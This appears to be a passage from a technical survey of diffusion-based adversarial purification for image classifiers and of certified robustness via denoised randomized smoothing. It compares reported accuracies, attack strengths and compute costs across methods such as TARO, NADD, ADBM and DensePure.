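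The DiffBreak result is equally hard to interpret. TARO-AA kept 94.7% accuracy on perturbations computed against a version of DiffPure and 90.1% when the attacker targeted TARO-AA itself, a difference of about three of the 64 images. Either smooth changes of colour can hardly fool this purifier, or the direct attack wasn't much better than an attack on a different system. Raising the limit on the perturbation until every image failed would help decide between these explanations.

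The evidence for TARO is more straightforward when there is no attacker. Across five kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10, it raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 89.1%. As with DDA on ImageNet, most of the gain came from images with Gaussian noise, where accuracy rose from 45.6% to 92.0%. Accuracy on brightened images fell from 93.8% to 91.3%.

### Purifying an embedding

CLIPure is another purifier that searches, but it purifies the image's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the image in CLIP, a model trained on images and text. One version uses the cosine similarity between embeddings as its objective and had a reported accuracy of 91.1% at 8/255. The other uses a diffusion model and had a reported accuracy of 88.0% at the same setting.

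Both fell to 0.0% when *TARO* repeated the attack with complete gradients. The original test had made the mistake, described earlier, of treating the purifier's own gradient as a constant. Averaging over more random runs can't fix this, because every run is missing the same term.

AutoAttack's weakness against random defences doesn't cast doubt on these zeros, because AutoAttack itself produced them. The result doesn't rule out purifying embeddings as a defence. But CLIP's encoder processes the attacked image before the purifier can act, and by then a small change in pixels may have become a large change in the embedding.

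### Adding more noise

NADD starts with far more noise than DiffPure. On CIFAR-10 its noise has a standard deviation of 16, whereas Liu and colleagues used 0.5 with the same type of diffusion model. So much noise would erase the picture, so NADD pulls the result back toward a target x̄ near the input. The target is the input plus a random offset with a length between 0.75 and 1. Each denoising step mixes the diffusion model's own update with this pull, which has the weight

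w = ((t − t₁) / t_N)^β,

where t is the current noise level and t₁ and t_N are the lowest and highest in the schedule. Below a noise level of about 0.6, the pull stops and the diffusion model works alone.

The point at which the pull toward x̄ stops matters because x̄ contains the attack. *NADD* reports that accuracy under attack was close to zero when the pull continued to the end. Stopping earlier gave better protection but lowered clean accuracy.

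The large initial noise may matter less than the method's name (Noise Amplified Diffusion Defence) suggests. On CIFAR-10, β is 0.03, which keeps w near 0.9 throughout the pull. In the published formula, each step then closes about 90% of the gap between the current image and x̄, so two steps remove about 99% of the initial noise. The final stage therefore receives something close to the attacked input plus a small random offset. This stage probably does most of the purifying, though the initial noise has some effect, since accuracy under attack rose as that noise was increased up to 16.

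NADD's best-known result is 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, with 76.2% on clean images. *NADD* calls this a record for both purification and adversarial training, but the adversarially trained models in its comparison date from 2019 to 2021. The ImageNet figure also comes from AutoAttack alone, which is less effective against randomness. On CIFAR-10, the evaluators used both AutoAttack and PGD with averaged gradients. NADD kept 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with up to 63.4% for adversarially trained networks with the same architecture. Under PGD, it kept 59.5%, compared with up to 66.0% for those networks.

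### Steering with the classifier

COUP uses a classifier to guide denoising, so that the purified image keeps the information needed to predict its label. *NADD* points out that if the attack has already caused the classifier to predict the wrong label, this guidance can move the image further toward that label.

Liu and colleagues tested COUP and DiffPure with the same type of diffusion model and the same attack, which used exact gradients, 20 steps and 10 runs per gradient. COUP had slightly higher clean accuracy (90.3% versus 89.3%) but lower accuracy under attack (50.8% versus 56.0%). COUP's guidance seems to have preserved clean images a little better without adding protection.

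### Comparison with adversarial training

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except in the last row, which is for ImageNet at 4/255. "Runs" is the number of purifications per prediction. None of the tests used worst-of-N scoring.

| Purifier | Clean | Under attack | Attack | Exact gradients | Runs | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure with ADDT | 89.9% | 55.8% | PGD, 200 steps | Yes | 1 | 1,024 |
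| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | PGD, 200 steps | Yes | 1 | 512, three times |
| COUP | 90.3% | 50.8% | PGD, 20 steps | Yes | 1 | 1,024 |
| NADD | 90.2% | 59.5% | PGD, 200 steps | Where feasible | 1 | 512 |
| TARO | 93.4% | 88.3% | PGD, 20 steps | No | 20 | 512 |
| TARO | 90.6% | 71.1% | AutoAttack | Yes | Not stated | 128 |
| TARO-AA | 91.0% | 87.5% | AutoAttack | Yes | Not stated | 128 |
| CLIPure, cosine version | Not stated | 0.0% | AutoAttack | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
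| NADD, ImageNet | 76.2% | 44.2% | AutoAttack | Where feasible | 1 | 512 |

The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench reaches 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% under attack. Among the purifiers tested against PGD with many steps and accurate gradients, NADD has the highest accuracy under attack, 14 points below that model. ADBM is 26 points below it under attack, although its clean accuracy is within two points. Differences between the purifiers are less certain, because the studies used different classifiers and diffusion models.

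In the table, only TARO-AA and TARO (when tested with approximate gradients) have higher accuracy under attack than the RobustBench model. TARO-AA's 87.5% was measured on 128 images, so its margin of error is about six points, which is smaller than its lead over the RobustBench model. A bigger uncertainty is that PGD with complete gradients, many steps and averaging might succeed where AutoAttack failed. Until someone runs that test, these results don't establish that purification has overtaken adversarial training on this task.

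At higher resolution the gap can be wider. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, under attacks of size 4/255, ADBM kept 25.2% accuracy, compared with 50.3% for an adversarially trained network. ADBM did better against l2 attacks of size 2, which neither had trained on, with 61.3% compared with the network's 23.8%. A purifier is therefore more attractive to a defender who is unsure what kind of attack to expect.

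### The cost of each prediction

An adversarially trained classifier needs one pass through one network. A purifier adds a diffusion model to the classifier. For ADBM on CIFAR-10, the diffusion model has 104 million parameters and the classifier has 267 million. Newer designs run the diffusion model fewer times.

| System | Time per image | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 100 steps, CIFAR-10 | 4.42 s | RTX 3090, one image at a time |
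| ADBM, 5 steps, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 s | RTX 3090, one image at a time |
| ADBM, 1 step, CIFAR-10 | 0.06 s | RTX 3090, one image at a time |
| TARO, 20 steps and 20 runs, CIFAR-10 | About 0.9 s | A100, batches of 128 |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | 4.13 s | H100 |
| NADD, ImageNet | 1.08 s | H100 |

The figure for TARO is an estimate. Its developers measured 1.38 seconds for five steps on a batch of 128 images, or 0.011 seconds per image, but the CIFAR-10 tests used four times as many steps and 20 purifications.

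ADBM's speed comes mainly from the deterministic DDIM sampler, which DiffPure can use too. With a single DDIM step, DiffPure kept 43.0% accuracy at 8/255 and ADBM 45.7%, both close to their results with five steps. The usual random sampler needs more steps, and with only one, its accuracy on clean images was just 17.6%.

*NADD* claims a 47-fold speed-up over a purifier by Lee and Kim that runs the diffusion process eight times, but it is about four times as fast as DiffPure on the same hardware.

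Faster purifiers also take less computation to attack. An attack with 200 steps and 20 runs per gradient calls DiffPure's diffusion network 400,000 times for one image when denoising takes 100 steps, and 20,000 times when it takes five steps. Liu and colleagues needed about a week on eight graphics cards to attack 1,024 ImageNet pictures this way, which helps explain why so many published tests use fewer images or weaker attacks.

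## Certificates from denoising and voting

Attacks can only give an upper limit on a defence's robust accuracy, while randomized smoothing gives a lower limit. It can provide a certificate for an individual image, guaranteeing at a stated confidence that no change below a given l2 size will alter the prediction. Like purification, randomized smoothing adds noise to the image and can remove that noise with a diffusion model, but the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the diffusion model works.

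### From votes to a certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. They start with any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g. For an image x, g returns the label that f gives most often to copies of x with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Certifying a prediction takes four steps:

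1. Make 100 noisy copies of x, classify them with f, and take the commonest label as the candidate.
2. Make a much larger set of new noisy copies, usually 10,000 or 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate. Using new copies keeps the choice of candidate from biasing the count.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that f gives a noisy copy the candidate label. The usual confidence is 99.9%.
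4. If p is above 1/2, return the label with the certified radius R = σ Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. Otherwise, abstain.

The label that g returns is then the same for every change to x with an l2 size below R.

For example, if p is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. The candidate needs more than 90% of the votes, because the count is only an estimate of the probability. It needs 90.3% if there are 100,000 votes, and 99% if there are 100.

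The number of votes also limits the radius. Even if all N votes agree, the bound p is 0.001^(1/N) at 99.9% confidence. This gives a radius of 3.2σ for 10,000 votes and 3.8σ for 100,000, so ten times as many votes extend the limit by only about a fifth. Raising σ also extends it, but makes the noisy copies harder to classify, which lowers p.

### Why the guarantee holds for any classifier

Suppose an attacker shifts the image by a change of length d. The noisy copies of the original and the attacked image form two Gaussian clouds whose centres are d/σ standard deviations apart. If d is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap heavily. Because the same f classifies both clouds, a label that wins by a wide margin in one must also get a large share of the votes in the other.

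To find the worst case, imagine that the attacker also designs f, which has to give the right label to a share p of the first cloud. The most harmful design places those right answers where the second cloud is thinnest, on the side facing away from the shift. The boundary between right and wrong answers is then flat and at right angles to the shift, and the share of right answers in the second cloud is

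Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

The worst-case share of right answers stays above 1/2 as long as d is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. In the example, a change of length 0.5 could lower the share from 90% to 61% at worst, and a change of length 0.64 could lower it to 50%. Nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because f might have this flat boundary. Most networks don't, so the true robust radius is often larger.

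The proof makes no assumptions about how f works, so f can be random, and it can consist of a denoiser followed by a classifier. A poor denoiser causes more mistakes on noisy copies, which lowers p and leads to smaller certificates or more abstentions, but the certificates remain valid. If a denoiser turned every CIFAR-10 image into the same grey square, the classifier would always give the same label. The certificates would then be the largest the vote count allows, but the label would be correct only about 10% of the time.

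The generative model therefore determines how accurate the system is under noise, while the noise and the vote provide the guarantee. Exact gradients through the denoiser don't help an attacker whose change is smaller than R, because the proof covers the worst possible f. The guarantee also holds whether the change moves the input off the data manifold or along it.

### Adding a denoiser

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, instead put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.5, a denoiser raised the certified accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 4% to 33%. The figure was 31% when they treated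 the classifier as a black box and trained the denoiser with substitute classifiers. They also used the method on four commercial image-recognition services whose networks they couldn't inspect.

Salman and colleagues point out that their denoiser only needs to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, not the attack. Removing Gaussian noise is a much better understood problem. On CIFAR-10, denoisers trained to preserve the classifier's label gave higher certified accuracy than those trained only to restore the pixels.

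Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. To match the model's noise to σ, they choose the diffusion time at which its scaling factor α satisfies

(1 − α) / α = σ²

and multiply the noisy image by √α. They then denoise it in a single step with Tweedie's formula and classify the result. This gave 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, without training or adjusting any network.

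Part of the improvement over Salman and colleagues came from a much stronger classifier, but the denoiser mattered too. With a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified 55.7% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 41% for Salman and colleagues. Training the denoiser on many noise levels seems to help. At σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labelled 60.1% of images from a denoiser trained only at that level and 72.3% of images from one trained on the full range.

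The usual random reverse process did worse than a single denoising step. It produced sharper images, but some of the added details belonged to a different class. A deterministic sampler with 18 steps did better than a single step, so the number of steps doesn't fully explain the problem. At σ = 1, the deterministic sampler raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8%, though it needed 35 network calls per image.

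Xiao and colleagues kept the random process in DensePure but used voting to reduce its mistakes. DensePure denoises each noisy copy 40 times, using 10 steps each time, and counts the most common label as that copy's single vote. Taking more denoising steps raised certified accuracy with this inner vote but lowered it without the vote.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, adapt the classifier to the denoiser's mistakes. If ε is the added noise and ε̂ is the model's estimate of it, the denoised image is

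x + σ(ε − ε̂).

The method searches for noise that makes the classifier mislabel the image, then trains the classifier on the resulting image. It therefore loses the convenience of leaving the classifier unchanged.

The tables show certified accuracy at different l2 radii, using the best noise level for each entry. The first is for ImageNet.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
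| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues | 33% | 14% | 6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The second is for CIFAR-10.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
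| Cohen and colleagues | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| Salman and colleagues | 56% | 41% | 28% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Carlini and colleagues, classifier adapted | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

The ImageNet results of Xiao and colleagues and of Hedayatnia and colleagues are too close to rank. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their margin of error is up to 10 points. Xiao and colleagues tested 500 and reran Carlini and colleagues' method on the same images. DensePure beat that method by between 4 and 11 points, and at most radii the gap was smaller than the table suggests.

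Diffusion models help least at large radii, which require a lot of noise. At a radius of 3.0, Carlini and colleagues' system had a certified accuracy of 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best network trained specially for smoothing. They suggest that when the input is extremely noisy, the diffusion model adds content that was not in the original input.

### How small the certified changes are

An l2 radius of 1.0 covers a change of 255 steps to one colour value, or 8 steps to each of 1,000 values. But an l-infinity attack may change every value in the image. On CIFAR-10, the largest 8/255 attack has an l2 size of 1.74. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so even a 4/255 attack can reach

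(4/255) × √150,528 = 6.09.

Conversely, a certificate with radius R covers every l-infinity change of up to R divided by the square root of the number of colour values in the image. The radius of 0.64 in the example covers changes of up to 2.9/255 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it covers changes of up to 0.4/255, which is less than the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0 is 46.6%, and it can't be higher at 1.74, because certified accuracy never rises with the radius. The perturbations in Liu and Wei's test averaged only 1.08, but a defender can't assume that an attacker will use less than the full budget.

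On ImageNet, the largest radius in the table is less than half of 6.09. Certifying 6.09 with σ = 1 would take about 12 billion votes, all correct. Doubling σ would lower the required p to 99.9%, but the noise's standard deviation would then be twice the full range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images can tolerate more noise, which partly offsets this.

An l2 certificate also covers some changes that an l-infinity budget excludes. For example, a change of 0.4 to one colour value has an l2 size of 0.4, but far exceeds an l-infinity budget of 8/255. These certificates therefore suit small or concentrated changes better than slight changes across the whole image.

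### Why a single purification has no certificate

DiffPure and its classifier could serve as f, but DiffPure normally returns the label from a single run instead of the winner of a vote. In the example, a change of length 0.5 is within the certified radius of 0.64, so the vote would still return the right label. But the change could reduce the share of runs that return the right label to 61%, so a single run could be wrong 39% of the time.

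DiffPure's usual noise is also too weak to certify robustness against the attacks it is meant to stop. On CIFAR-10, σ is about 0.17, so even 100,000 unanimous votes would give a radius of only 0.65, far below the 1.74 needed. A small vote, like the ten-run vote that Kassis and colleagues tested, adds almost no guarantee, because even ten unanimous votes give p = 0.501 at 99.9% confidence, and so a radius of almost zero.

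### Cost

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, even without a denoiser. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 images this way would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. If each certificate has 99.9% confidence, up to 50 of them could be wrong on average.

A diffusion model adds to the computation. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processes 825 images per second, so 100,000 votes take about two minutes. For ImageNet, they report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. Taken literally, 10,000 votes would take about four hours, or about eight minutes if the 1.5 seconds is for the whole batch. DensePure needs 400 diffusion calls for each vote, or 4 million for 10,000 votes on one ImageNet image.

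Making a prediction takes fewer votes than certifying one, so a developer can certify a set of test images once to estimate how robust the system is, then deploy it with fewer votes. With 100 votes and no denoiser, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet system took 0.15 seconds per prediction. It abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% with 10,000 votes. Attackers can also force abstentions with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius, so the system needs a fallback for when it abstains.

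Several methods are designed to reduce the computation required. *DiffSmooth* (2023) replaces DensePure's repeated denoising with repeated classification, which takes much less computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast as ordinary smoothing. Its method treats the network as approximately linear near each input. Its published figures for l1 changes can't be compared with the l2 results above. *RRISE* investigates whether information from other images can replace most of the votes for a new one.

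*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) provides certificates without noise or voting. It uses networks whose output can't change by more than the input does, so the winning label's margin directly gives a certified radius. This guarantee is certain rather than very probable. The method scaled to networks with one to two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at a radius of 1 over earlier networks of this type. However, it requires training a special network, while denoised smoothing can use an existing one.

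### Are certificates worth it?

Kassis and colleagues object that certificates for diffusion purifiers require thousands of runs per input and cover only small l2 changes, missing larger ones that people still can't see. The size limit is a serious weakness. The even brightness shift of 16/255 mentioned earlier has an l2 size of 3.5 on CIFAR-10, far beyond any radius in the table for that dataset.

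Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that a certificate doesn't guarantee a correct label, since an attacked image can receive a certificate for its wrong label. If a system certifies an incoming image with a radius of 0.6, the unattacked original is guaranteed to have the same label only if the attack was smaller than 0.6. The user therefore still has to assume a limit on the size of the attack. Cullen and colleagues also warn that revealing certified radii can help attackers, because they can then avoid searching inside those radii.

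A certificate's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on how well someone attacked the system. Better attacks have already lowered DiffPure's reported robust accuracy, but no later attack can lower the accuracies Carlini and colleagues certified.
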